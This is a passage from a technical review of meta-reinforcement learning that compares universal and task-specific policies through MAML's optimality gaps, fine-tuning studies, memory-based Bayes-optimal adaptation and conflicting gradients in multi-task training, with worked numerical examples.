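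Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, made the most direct comparison. They trained a conditioned policy for a humanoid robot on two tasks. One was getting up after a fall, where saving energy traded off against resisting pushes. The other was walking, where long strides traded off against resisting pushes. As with the four-legged robot, the preference vector affected only these goals, and the other rewards stayed fixed.

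The network contains five sub-networks, called experts, spaced evenly along the range of preferences. The preference vector determines how much each expert contributes to the robot's movements. In a version trained for comparison, the network learned how to mix the experts. Preference-based mixing increased the hypervolume from 306 to 314 on the getting-up task and from 0.14 to 0.20 on the walking task.

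The policy's behavior varied widely with the preference vector. With all the weight on saving energy, the robot used 463 joules on average and stayed up after a strong push in 62% of trials. With all the weight on resisting pushes, it used 666 joules and stayed up in 97%. With equal weights, it used 518 joules and stayed up in 76%. An existing controller with fixed weights used more energy (550 joules) and stayed up less often (69%), although its average joint torque was slightly lower. In walking, equal weights also gave longer strides and smaller deviations than the fixed-weight controller.

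A conventional baseline may have a different design or poorly chosen weights, so Li and colleagues also trained their own specialists, each for one fixed preference vector. Every policy trained for 12,000 iterations, so the conditioned policy had to learn the whole range of preferences in as many iterations as each specialist had for one. Li and colleagues compared the conditioned policy with each specialist at that specialist's preference and found "comparable performance" on both tasks. They plot the returns but don't tabulate them, so the result is good evidence against a large optimality gap on these two-goal tasks but cannot exclude a gap of a few per cent.

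## Why a few updates from a shared starting point can fall short

In the robot tests, a briefly adapted meta-policy did worse than separate policies on every problem, while one fine-tuned for much longer usually beat them. Meta-training produces a single starting point for many tasks, which helps explain the difference. Even the best possible shared starting point may be too far from a particular task's best policy for a few updates to reach it.

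### What MAML optimises

MAML trains a shared starting policy by simulating the adaptation that will follow. For each sampled task, the inner update moves a copy of this policy one step towards a higher return. The outer update then changes the starting policy so that the adapted copies perform better.

The outer update is expensive because a different start changes both where a copy begins and the gradient it follows. For an inner step of size α from parameters θ to θ′, the chain rule gives

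$$\nabla_\theta J_\tau(\theta'_\tau)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2 J_\tau(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_\tau(\theta'_\tau)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇²J is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the policy's parameters. Variants that use less computation drop ∇²J. Xu and Zhu point out that even ordinary MAML simplifies the calculation by treating its estimates of how good each action is as fixed data, although they depend on the starting policy.

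MAML's objective is the average return after the planned number of inner updates, regardless of what the policy could reach with more. Because it is an average, a high return on some tasks can make up for a low return on others. Engineers usually fix the inner step size in advance, although *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can also be learned. The same survey reports that the early layers of a MAML-trained network barely change during adaptation. Most of what the network has learned is therefore already in the starting point, and a few updates may do little for a task that needs something different.

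### A worked example

Suppose a policy consists of a single number, the action a, and its return on a task is

$$J(a)=-c\,(a-t)^2$$

The best action a is t, where the return is 0, and c sets how steeply the return falls on either side. The four equally likely tasks combine t = 1 or −1 with c = 1 or 4. The loss is c(a − t)², which here equals the optimality gap.

The gradient of the return is −2c(a − t), so one step of size α gives

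$$a'-t=(1-2\alpha c)(a-t)$$

Each step multiplies the distance to the best action by 1 − 2αc and the loss by (1 − 2αc)². For either value of c, the loss after one step, averaged over the two targets, is c(1 − 2αc)²(a² + 1). No starting point does better than a = 0, whatever the step size. At a = 0, the initial loss is 1 on the shallow tasks (c = 1) and 4 on the steep ones (c = 4). The table shows how much of that loss remains.

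| Step size | Steep tasks, one step | Shallow tasks, one step | Steep tasks, five steps | Shallow tasks, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 9 times the initial loss | 0% | 59,049 times the initial loss | 0% |

A step of 0.125 solves the steep tasks exactly but covers only a quarter of the distance on the shallow ones. A step of 0.5 solves the shallow tasks but overshoots on the steep ones, moving the policy from 0 to 4 when the best action is 1. Tuning the step size hardly helps. The best value, about 0.131, gives an average loss of 0.277 after one step, compared with 0.281 for a step of 0.125.

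More steps close the gap only if the step size is small enough. With a step size of 0.125, eight steps reduce the loss on the shallow tasks to 1% of its starting value. With a step size of 0.5, each step triples the distance to the optimum on the steep tasks. Any step size below 0.25 solves all four tasks, given enough steps.

Varying the step size is quicker. A step of 0.125 followed by one of 0.5 solves every task. The first step brings the gradient of the steep tasks to zero, so the second leaves them unchanged and solves the shallow ones. Every case starts from 0, so the remaining loss depends only on the number and size of the updates.

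Another way to avoid overshooting is to test each change before accepting it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, adapted a four-legged robot by trying a batch of random changes to its policy's parameters, keeping whichever version scored best, and repeating. If the scores contain no noise, this never lowers the return. The robot first learned to walk in simulation. They then lowered its battery voltage and put a 500-gram weight on one side, which made it turn instead of walking straight. It needed 50 episodes, or 150 seconds of real data, to walk significantly better.

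Song and colleagues use the term "adaptation gap" for the return after adaptation minus the return before it. On the shallow tasks, one step of 0.125 gives an adaptation gap of 0.44 and leaves an optimality gap of 0.56. A large adaptation gap means that the updates helped, but it doesn't measure how much return is still missing.

### Two standards of comparison

Suppose MAML trains imperfectly in the four-task example and ends up with a start of 0.4 instead of 0, the best shared start. After one step of 0.125, its average loss is 0.326, which is 0.045 more than the 0.281 it would get from the best start. Each task's own optimum has zero loss, so the average shortfall against task-specific optima is 0.326.

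The stricter gap always splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_\tau(\pi^*_\tau)-J_\tau(\pi_{U_\tau(\theta)})\big]}_{\text{gap to the task optima}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_\tau(\pi_{U_\tau(\theta^*)})-J_\tau(\pi_{U_\tau(\theta)})\big]}_{\text{gap to the best shared start}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_\tau(\pi^*_\tau)-J_\tau(\pi_{U_\tau(\theta^*)})\big]}_{\text{gap the best shared start leaves}}$$

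Here θ* is the best shared start and U is the adaptation. Better meta-training can remove the first term on the right, 0.045 in the example. Reducing the second term, 0.281, requires changing the adaptation itself, with more steps, different steps or more data. A method can therefore provably find the best shared start and still perform poorly on every task.

### Xu and Zhu's bound

Xu and Zhu set out to limit the stricter gap, and they also changed the adaptation rule. MAML uses each batch of data for a single gradient step. Their rule collects one batch with the meta-policy and then solves a whole optimisation problem on it:

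$$\theta'_\tau=\arg\max_\theta\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\rho_\theta\,Q_\tau\big]-\lambda\,D_\tau(\phi,\theta)^2\Big\}$$

φ stands for the meta-policy's parameters, and the average is over the data the meta-policy collected. Q is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following the meta-policy. The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the meta-policy's, so the first term favours actions that led to high returns. D measures how far the new policy has moved from the meta-policy. The penalty is necessary because the data become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the meta-policy. A larger λ keeps the two policies closer together.

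Different choices of D turn the rule into several standard methods, including a form of PPO. If D is the distance between parameters and a linear approximation replaces the first term, the rule becomes a single gradient step, as in MAML, with a step size inversely proportional to λ.

For policies that store a separate set of action probabilities for every situation, Xu and Zhu prove that the expected optimality gap, averaged over the course of meta-training, satisfies

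$$\text{average gap}\ \le\ h\!\left(\frac{K}{T}+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\right)+\frac{2(1+\gamma)A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\,V$$

$$V=\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[D_\tau^2(\pi_\theta,\pi^*_\tau)\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Number of outer updates |
| K, M | Constants that depend on the largest reward, γ, A_max and λ |
| h | A function that turns the size of the outer gradient into a limit on the shortfall from the best shared start |
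| γ | Discount factor |
| A_max | The most that one action can be better or worse than the policy's average action |
| ε | The smallest share of its discounted time that any policy spends in any situation, on any task |
| V | Variance of the task optima: their average squared distance from the most central policy |

The first term covers training error. It shrinks as T grows and disappears in the limit if h is zero when the gradient is zero. The second term does not depend on T. If a task has several optimal policies, V is computed with the one closest to the centre.

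The variance term comes from three steps. First, Xu and Zhu choose λ so that the adaptation rule maximises a lower bound on the true return, apart from a constant. The adapted policy scores at least as well on this bound as the task's optimal policy, so adaptation from any start leaves a gap of at most a constant times the squared distance from the start to the task's optimum. Second, averaging over tasks from the most central start turns the squared distance into V. Third, the best shared start does at least as well as the central one, so the same limit on the average gap applies to it.

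The proof requires that policies keep reaching every situation, so that ε is above zero. This holds, for example, if every situation has some chance of coming first. The proof also requires the function h to exist, which ensures that when the outer objective is nearly flat, training is close to the best shared start rather than stalled somewhere worse. Xu and Zhu take this condition from earlier work. Their version for neural networks also requires the network's output to change smoothly with its parameters, and it measures V as a distance between parameters.

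The constants can be very large. With γ = 0.8, the factor in front of V is 90 × A_max/ε. In a world with 16 situations, ε cannot exceed 1/16, so the factor is at least 1,440 × A_max. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 5 at this discount. If A_max is 1, the variance term alone would exceed 5 unless V were below about 0.0035, which would require nearly identical task optima.

An upper bound limits how large a gap can be but does not prove that one exists. If the worked example had only its two steep tasks, the optima at 1 and −1 would still have a variance of 1, yet one update from 0 with a step size of 0.125 would solve both. Distant optima therefore do not guarantee a shortfall. Proving a shortfall requires a lower bound, like the one Ye and colleagues derived for policies deployed without trial runs, or a direct calculation, as for the shallow tasks.

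### How the bound and the rule performed

Xu and Zhu tested the bound on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which a policy must reach a goal without falling into holes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. They made two sets of 20 tasks, in which each square had a 30% chance of being a hole in the high-variance set and a 10% chance in the low-variance set. After one adaptation, the average optimality gap was below the bound in both sets, and close to it for one choice of D. Adapting by an ordinary policy-gradient step left a gap larger than the bound.

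The test is weaker evidence about the theorem's constants. It used λ values from 0.02 to 0.5, whereas the theorem's formula for tabular policies, 2A_max/((1 − γ)ε), would give at least 160 × A_max on a 16-square grid. The gradient-step result also matters for MAML, which Xu and Zhu present as a special case of their framework. The theorem covers the full solution of their optimisation problem, but MAML takes one approximate step towards it, so the bound does not automatically apply.

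The rule was also tested on two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Ant, which had to run at a target speed or in a target direction. It did best in all four settings. On the two direction tasks, its returns were about 25% better than those of MAML and two related methods. A second round of adaptation added about 10% to the new rule's returns in one comparison and almost nothing to those of the older methods. Reusing the data added little computing time. The extra optimisation took about 15% of the total, while collecting data and estimating action values took more than 70%. These results show that one gradient step had left usable information in the data. They do not measure the remaining optimality gap, because the comparison included no task-specific policies.

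### When the inner loop helps

A simpler method is to train one policy, without an inner loop, to maximize average return across tasks, then fine-tune it on each new task. In the four-task example, this also gives a starting point of 0, so MAML's inner loop provides no benefit.

With only two of the tasks left, the shallow one has its best action at 1 and the steep one at −1. Joint training settles at −0.6, because errors on the steep task raise the loss more. From there, one update with a step size of 0.125 solves the steep task but leaves the shallow one with a loss of 1.44. MAML instead minimizes the loss after the update. Because one update solves the steep task from anywhere, MAML starts at 1, where the shallow task needs no adaptation. Both tasks are then solved after one update.

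Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, prove a general version of this for linear prediction problems. They call a task hard if gradient descent makes slow progress on it, like the shallow tasks here. If hard and easy tasks differ enough in this respect, and there is plenty of data for adaptation, the gaps to the task optima satisfy approximately

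$$\frac{\text{gap after joint training}}{\text{gap after MAML}}\approx 1+\frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

$R$ is the distance between the centre of the hard tasks' optima and the centre of the easy tasks' optima, and $r_H$ is the spread of the hard tasks' optima. MAML therefore helps most when the hard tasks resemble each other and differ from the easy ones. If the two centres coincide, the ratio is 1.

They found the same pattern in recognising handwritten characters from one example each. The hard tasks required telling apart characters from the same alphabet. MAML was 81.2% accurate on new hard tasks when the hard training tasks came from five alphabets, and 95.4% when they came from one. Joint training was about 45% accurate in both cases.

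### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

Recent comparisons favour different methods. In *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers pretrained one Ant policy on 1,000 combinations of gravity and friction, and it reached a target return on 31% of them. Further joint training left the figure at 31%. Using the same budget to fine-tune three or four copies, each on its own part of the range, raised it to between 88% and 99.5%.

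The results depended heavily on how the training budget was divided. The successful version repeatedly predicted which copy would gain most from more training. Splitting the smallest budget equally between three copies reached only 26%, less than the policy had before fine-tuning. The benefit also varied between problems. For delivery routes with time windows, one comparison gave 46.0% for joint training and 46.2% for specialisation. These figures are the percentage of tasks above a threshold, using the best copy for each task, not the average optimality gap. The study did not test MAML.

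In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026) predicted how the brains of two monkeys would respond to stimulation, treating each of 40 recording sessions as a task. With MAML pretraining, a model needed 50% to 90% less calibration data to match the accuracy of one trained on a single session. With 1,000 calibration examples, pretraining reduced the number of sessions with near-total failures from 16 to 1. The comparison models had no pretraining, so these results do not show whether simpler pretraining would have done as well. This was also a prediction problem, so the model did not have to explore or choose actions.

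*Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) compares MAML with ordinary pretraining for language models of four sizes. When adaptation changed only the final layer, the largest MAML model scored higher than its ordinarily pretrained counterpart on eight of nine datasets, while the smallest did so on only three. On English, the largest MAML model scored 0.420 out of 1, compared with 0.366 for ordinary pretraining. The positive results in these two studies fit the theory, because the starting point matters more when a small calibration set or a frozen network restricts adaptation.

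The case for meta-learning weakens with more data. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) reports tests in which simulated robots copied a new behaviour from 1, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations. It concludes that fine-tuning may be more practical when more demonstrations are available, because it avoids computationally demanding meta-training. Pretraining on many environments beat pretraining on one in most conditions, which suggests that variety in the training tasks provides much of the benefit.

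Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, made the broadest comparison in reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier tests had mostly used variations of one task, such as running at different speeds, so they tested on entirely new levels, manipulation tasks and games. They used Reptile instead of MAML. Reptile is a simpler related method that trains on one task at a time and moves the starting point towards the resulting weights.

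On the video game CoinRun, Reptile and joint training followed by fine-tuning were each given 100 million training steps, then 2 million steps to adapt to each of 20 new levels. Joint training followed by fine-tuning learned faster and reached higher final performance. On robot manipulation, the two were about equal. On Atari games, with 100,000 steps of adaptation, training from scratch was competitive with both, so neither starting point gave a reliable advantage.

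*Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020), an earlier study, gives a reason for these results. It compared MAML with joint training on eight simulated control problems, giving both the same number of training steps and up to five updates on each new task. Joint training did at least as well on most of the eight problems. MAML did better on two, once it had enough training data and at least one update.

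Gao and Sener explain this as a trade-off. MAML's objective is more suitable than joint training's, but harder to optimise. Under the known guarantees, halving the size of the remaining gradient takes 16 times as many samples for joint training and 64 times as many for MAML. With limited samples, a well-trained joint solution can therefore be the better starting point.

### When longer fine-tuning removes the gap

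In the worked example, enough small steps remove the gap from any start. With more complicated policies, the updates must also avoid overshooting, use enough data to estimate their direction, and lead from the start to the task's best policy rather than a worse local optimum. Some of Chen and colleagues' humanoid specialists failed the last condition because they learned to fall over instead of walking.

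There is little direct evidence on how much fine-tuning is enough. Mandi and colleagues compared their fine-tuned policies with policies trained from scratch for the same short time, and the policies trained from scratch may have been far from optimal. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested MAML on *Meta-World+*, a standard set of robot-arm tasks, after ten episodes of adaptation, but did not test longer fine-tuning.

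Long fine-tuning also loses much of the advantage of a universal policy. At 2 million steps per level, adapting to 50 CoinRun levels takes as many steps as the original pretraining and leaves 50 policies to store. For users with different preferences, each new preference vector would need its own training run.

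## What it costs not to know the task

A policy with a memory chooses actions based on the rewards and observations so far, so it can adapt without the parameter updates that a fine-tuned meta-policy needs. While it gathers this evidence about the task, it can earn less reward than a policy given a correct description of the task.

### Adapting through memory

In a common design called RL², the policy is a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current situation, its last action and the last reward, then updates the memory and outputs an action. During training, a program draws a task at random, clears the memory, runs the network on the task and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total reward. The network never receives the task's name. After training, the parameters stay fixed and only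 the memory changes.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this procedure leads towards Bayesian reasoning. Let h be the history, meaning everything the network has received and done so far. Many training episodes may share the same history, and the tasks behind them occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives:

$$b(\tau\mid h)=\frac{p(\tau)\,P(h\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')\,P(h\mid\tau')}$$

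Here P(h | τ) is the probability that task τ would produce the observations and rewards in h, given the actions. The resulting list of probabilities, b, is the belief over tasks. A network that learns the best action for each history has therefore learned the best action for the belief that history produces, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

The memory can hold a summary of the history instead of all of it. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so the memory needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses, its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of those counts.

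The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return of all policies whose actions may depend on the history:

$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}}=\arg\max_{\pi(a\mid h)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[J_\tau(\pi)\big]$$

At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total of present and future reward under the current belief. That total includes the value of anything the action reveals.

Xu and Zhu compare memory-based policies with gradient-based adaptation. A memory-based policy uses new data only to identify a task within the training distribution, so it usually does better than gradient-based adaptation when data are very scarce and the tasks differ widely. Gradient updates can also improve a policy on tasks outside that distribution.

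### Two doors

Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of 1 per round for ten rounds and the other gives nothing, with each door equally likely to be the correct one. A policy that receives the correct door as an input earns 10. The Bayes-optimal policy has to guess in the first round, which earns 0.5 on average. The result shows which door is correct, so the policy earns 1 in each of the other nine rounds and averages 9.5 in total. A policy without memory averages 5 because it cannot use the first round's result.

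Now suppose a wrong choice ends the episode. A guess earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the best uninformed policy averages 5, and memory doesn't help. If the policy can also use one round to look through a window that shows which door has the reward, the Bayes-optimal policy looks first and earns 9.

The loss from not knowing the task is thus 0.5, 5 or 1, depending on how the policy can get the information. In the first game, the loss stays at 0.5 however many rounds there are, while in the second it is always half of the total. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who has to brake a few times to find out how slippery it is and loses time in the first episode.

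These losses come from missing information, so no policy without that information could avoid them, and further training would not help. A correct description of the task removes them, and a user who enters a preference vector provides one. A policy that has to infer the preference from a few examples of the user's choices still incurs some loss in gathering that evidence.

An unreliable description of the task can be worse than none. In the first game, a policy that always opens the stated door averages 10q if the statement is correct with probability q. When q is below 0.95, this is less than the 9.5 a policy can average without a description. A policy with memory can open the stated door first and switch if it pays nothing, which averages 9 + q, so memory is useful even when a description is available.

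Memory can help much more than it does in these games. *ECHO* (2026), on language agents that act over several turns, proves that for every d there is a d-step problem in which a policy that uses its belief always succeeds, while any policy that ignores it succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$, or 1 in 512 for ten steps. These problems are constructed to make the difference large, so they do not indicate how much memory helps on a typical task.

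### Separating missing information from poor training

Guha (2026), in *Planned Restlessness*, divides an algorithm's total loss into three parts. The setting is a series of episodes in which the quality of each option changes every time, while the odds behind those changes are unknown at first:

$$\underbrace{F-A}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{F-O}_{\text{not knowing the qualities}}+\underbrace{O-L}_{\text{not knowing the odds}}+\underbrace{L-A}_{\text{poor use of information}}$$

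| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Best total reward given the odds and the true qualities in each episode |
| O | Best total reward given the odds only |
| L | Best total reward when the learner starts with neither |
| A | Total reward of the algorithm in question |

Suppose one door pays in 90% of many episodes of the first door game. A policy that receives the correct door every time earns 10 per episode. A policy that receives only the odds opens the favoured door first and averages 9.9. A learner that starts without the odds averages 9.5 in the first episode. In the second episode, it can start with the door that paid before, which is correct 82% of the time, and average 9.82.

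The loss from not knowing each episode's door is 0.1 per episode, so its total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The loss from not knowing the odds falls from 0.4 in the first episode to 0.08 in the second. Guha proves that, if the odds are stable and several other conditions hold, the total loss from not knowing the odds grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode approaches zero. Only the last term, L − A, measures how badly the algorithm uses the information it has.

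A meta-trained network learns how often each task occurs in training, so it can perform worse if those odds later change. Suppose the left door paid in 90% of training episodes but the right door pays in 90% of later ones. The network still opens the left door first and averages 9.1, instead of the 9.9 it would average by opening the right door first. If a wrong choice ends the episode, it averages 1 instead of 9. Each door paid in some training episodes, so this loss comes from a wrong prior over familiar tasks.

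Some algorithms lose reward even with the right prior. Thompson sampling draws one task at random from the current belief and acts as if it were the true one. In the game with the window, a policy that knows which door has the reward has no reason to look, so Thompson sampling never looks and averages 5 instead of 9. Ortega and colleagues show that training a network to imitate experts who know each task produces a Thompson sampler. Copying task-specific policies is therefore a poor way to teach a universal policy to gather information. Guha constructs cases that limit how often each option can be used. In these cases, a form of Thompson sampling that starts with the right prior still loses at least a twelfth of a point per step.

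### How close trained networks come

In theory, fully successful meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal policy. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that this leaves open whether, in practice, a network can represent the Bayesian solution and whether training will find it.

On simple problems, the answer to both is yes. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average rewards. After training on 20-step episodes, the networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from the optimum, which the researchers could calculate for every task. But the networks' memories also kept irrelevant details, such as the order of earlier coin tosses.

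*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to harder problems. RL² came close to the optimum on two-armed bandits, including ones whose rewards changed over time, on steering a cart to a hidden goal, and on the easier versions of the Tiger task. In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening loses 1 and gives an unreliable hint. Opening a door at random would average −45, so a good policy listens first.

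RL² fell short on the hardest version, in which the tiger moved and the hints were least reliable. It also failed on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but its reward identified the best arm (0.3 meant arm 3). Compared with a policy that already knows the best arm, using the eleventh arm once loses 4.45 in reward on average, while trying the other arms one by one loses 18. RL² learned to use the eleventh arm first but did not consistently choose the arm it indicated.

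Another network with the same information learned the optimal policy, so missing information cannot explain this failure. That network's memory was trained to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate part learned to choose actions. Learning to gather information is hard when reward is the only training signal, because looking for a clue only lowers reward until the network can use the clue, and the network gets little practice at using clues until it looks for them. Predicting observations gives the memory something to learn in the meantime.

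Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, also train the belief module separately from the policy. They argue that noisy policy updates would otherwise tie the module's description of the task to the policy's current behaviour. Kuo and colleagues found no improvement in their tests when they let policy updates train the memory as well.

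Better task inference also helped when the hints' reliability changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both networks on a moving-tiger task with 70% reliable hints and tested them with 80% reliable ones. The predictive network averaged −15.9, near the optimum, and RL² averaged −25.6.

A network may earn good returns without updating its belief correctly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on bandits. The networks read a record of past actions and rewards and predict a good next action. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the original version of this method is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

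A true Thompson sampler's action probabilities would not change if someone reordered the record, or replaced the rewards with others that had the same total for each arm. Its current probabilities would also equal the average of its later ones over continuations it generated itself. The three types of transformer failed all but two of the tests that applied to them, yet one of them earned almost as much as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards. Each test used 5,000 samples and could detect very small deviations, so the failures are strong evidence that the updating is not exactly Bayesian, but weak evidence that it reduces return.

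The training objective also affects how much a policy explores. If training optimizes reward in each episode separately, a policy isn't rewarded for gathering information that helps only in the next one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that training language agents on their total reward across several episodes made them explore more in the puzzle game Minesweeper than ordinary reinforcement learning did. These agents also did better on harder tasks.

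### Why an uninformed policy may be cautious or random

A policy can lack information even when its observations contain the answer. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that marks the enclosure or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. After training in a few zoos, the robot reads all of their maps perfectly, so following the map looks like the best policy. But if it reads fewer than 95% of the maps in new zoos correctly, looking through the windows would be better.

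Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. The map shows the location, but the training data do not determine how to read every map. Similarly, a preference vector removes the need to identify the task only if the network has learned to respond to it correctly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the tasks in meta-learning really do vary, whereas its own setting has one true environment and the uncertainty comes entirely from limited data.

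Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. A policy had up to 20 tries to name the item in a picture and lost one point for each wrong answer. Standard training produced a policy that kept repeating its first answer, even after that answer proved wrong. Two modified versions matched it in training and did better on new pictures. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels from most to least probable.

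If the policy has no memory, the best it can do is randomise. Let p(y) be the probability that label y is correct and π(y) the probability that the policy chooses it. Without a limit on attempts, the expected number of wrong answers is

$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)}-1\right)$$

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). If two possible labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots of those probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the best policy without memory chooses the more likely label two-thirds of the time.

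| Policy | Average number of wrong answers in up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |
| Choose the likelier label with probability 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Choose the likelier label with probability 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Always choose the likelier label | 4.0 |

Randomising works here because it stops the policy from repeating a mistake indefinitely. It would do harm in the game where opening a wrong door ends the episode, because a policy that keeps changing doors soon opens a wrong one.

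Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues describe a maze with a series of left-or-right choices and the goal at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps going that way. With ten choices, it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it turned away from that side 10% of the time at each later choice, it would succeed on about 19% of attempts. A policy that chose at random throughout would succeed on about 0.1%.

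In other cases, the best response to uncertainty is caution. Ghosh and colleagues construct two equally likely tasks with three actions. Staying put gives a reward of 0 in both tasks. The second action gives 1 in one task and −2 in the other, and the third action does the reverse. Staying put is never the best action when the task is known, but it is the best choice for a policy without memory, because each of the other actions averages −0.5 per step. The trot in the earlier gait example was a similar compromise, since neither of the users with lopsided weights preferred it.

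Memory changes the best choice if the policy has time to use it. With two steps, a policy with memory can try the second action, lose 0.5 on average, and then take the action that gives a reward of 1. Its average total is 0.5, which is better than staying put. Cautious behaviour may therefore mean that a policy lacks memory or time, even if its training was perfect.

This caution does not imply risk aversion. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents consider only the expected return, so they would accept a small chance of disaster for a slightly higher average. Designers who want a policy to avoid such gambles have to change the training objective.

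Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical way to account for uncertainty. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 video-game levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. On new levels, the combined policy scored higher than standard training in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, standard training lowered the score on new levels below that of the initial random policy, a decline the combined policy avoided.

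## How training on one task can harm another

A universal policy can perform worse than task-specific policies even when it has a correct description of its task. Every task uses the same parameters, so an update that raises the return on one task also changes behaviour on the others. This can help, as when a robot that learns to grasp one object gets better at grasping another, but it can also make performance on other tasks worse, which is called negative transfer.

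### Shared parameters and conflicting gradients

A program that trains one policy on several tasks usually maximises the sum of their returns. The gradient of a task's return, $g_i$, points in the direction in which that return rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Each update follows the sum of the gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_j g_j,\qquad g_j=\nabla J_j(\theta)$$

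For a small step size α, the return on task i changes by about

$$\alpha\,g_i\cdot\sum_j g_j=\alpha\Big(\|g_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i}g_i\cdot g_j\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the progress the task would make alone, and the rest is the effect of the other tasks. Two gradients conflict if their inner product, $g_i\cdot g_j$, is negative, meaning the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees.

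Suppose a policy has two parameters and the gradients of its two tasks are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The gradients conflict because their inner product, −0.6, is negative. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8). To first order, an update along the sum with learning rate α improves each task by 0.4α, while an update along the task's own gradient would improve it by α. If the second task's rewards were five times as large, its gradient would be (−3, 4). The angle between the gradients would be the same, but their sum would be (−2, 4), so the second task would gain 22α and the first would lose 2α.

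Negative transfer depends on the return at the end of training, so a drop in one task's return after a single update does not establish it. The first task may recover once the second is nearly solved and the second task's gradient has shrunk. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, accept that conflicting gradients are harmless by themselves, because their sum is still the right direction for raising the total return. They argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the returns curve sharply. Because a gradient describes the return only near the current parameters, a full step under sharp curvature raises the dominant task's return by less than its gradient predicts and lowers the other task's return by more.

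Users with different preferences share the same goals, so their gradients conflict less than the gradients of the goals themselves. Suppose the gradients for speed and energy both have length 1 and have inner product c. Early in training, when the policy behaves the same way for every user, the gradients for users who weight speed and energy (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an inner product of 0.18 + 0.82c, so they conflict only if c is below about −0.22.

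### Conflict, reward size and capacity

Conflicting gradients, rewards of different sizes across tasks, and a network that is too small can all lower returns, but they need different remedies. A simple example with two tasks shows how these problems differ. The best action is 1 on task 1 and −1 on task 2, and the loss is the squared distance from the best action. The policy's action is b + cz, where the task label z is 1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. Both b and c start at 0, and c stays at 0 if the network is too small to use the label.

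| Case | Gradients at the start | Inner product | Final losses | Steps to remove 99% of task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network too small to use the label | 2 and −2 | −4 | 1 and 1 | never |
| Network uses the label | (2, 2) and (−2, 2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
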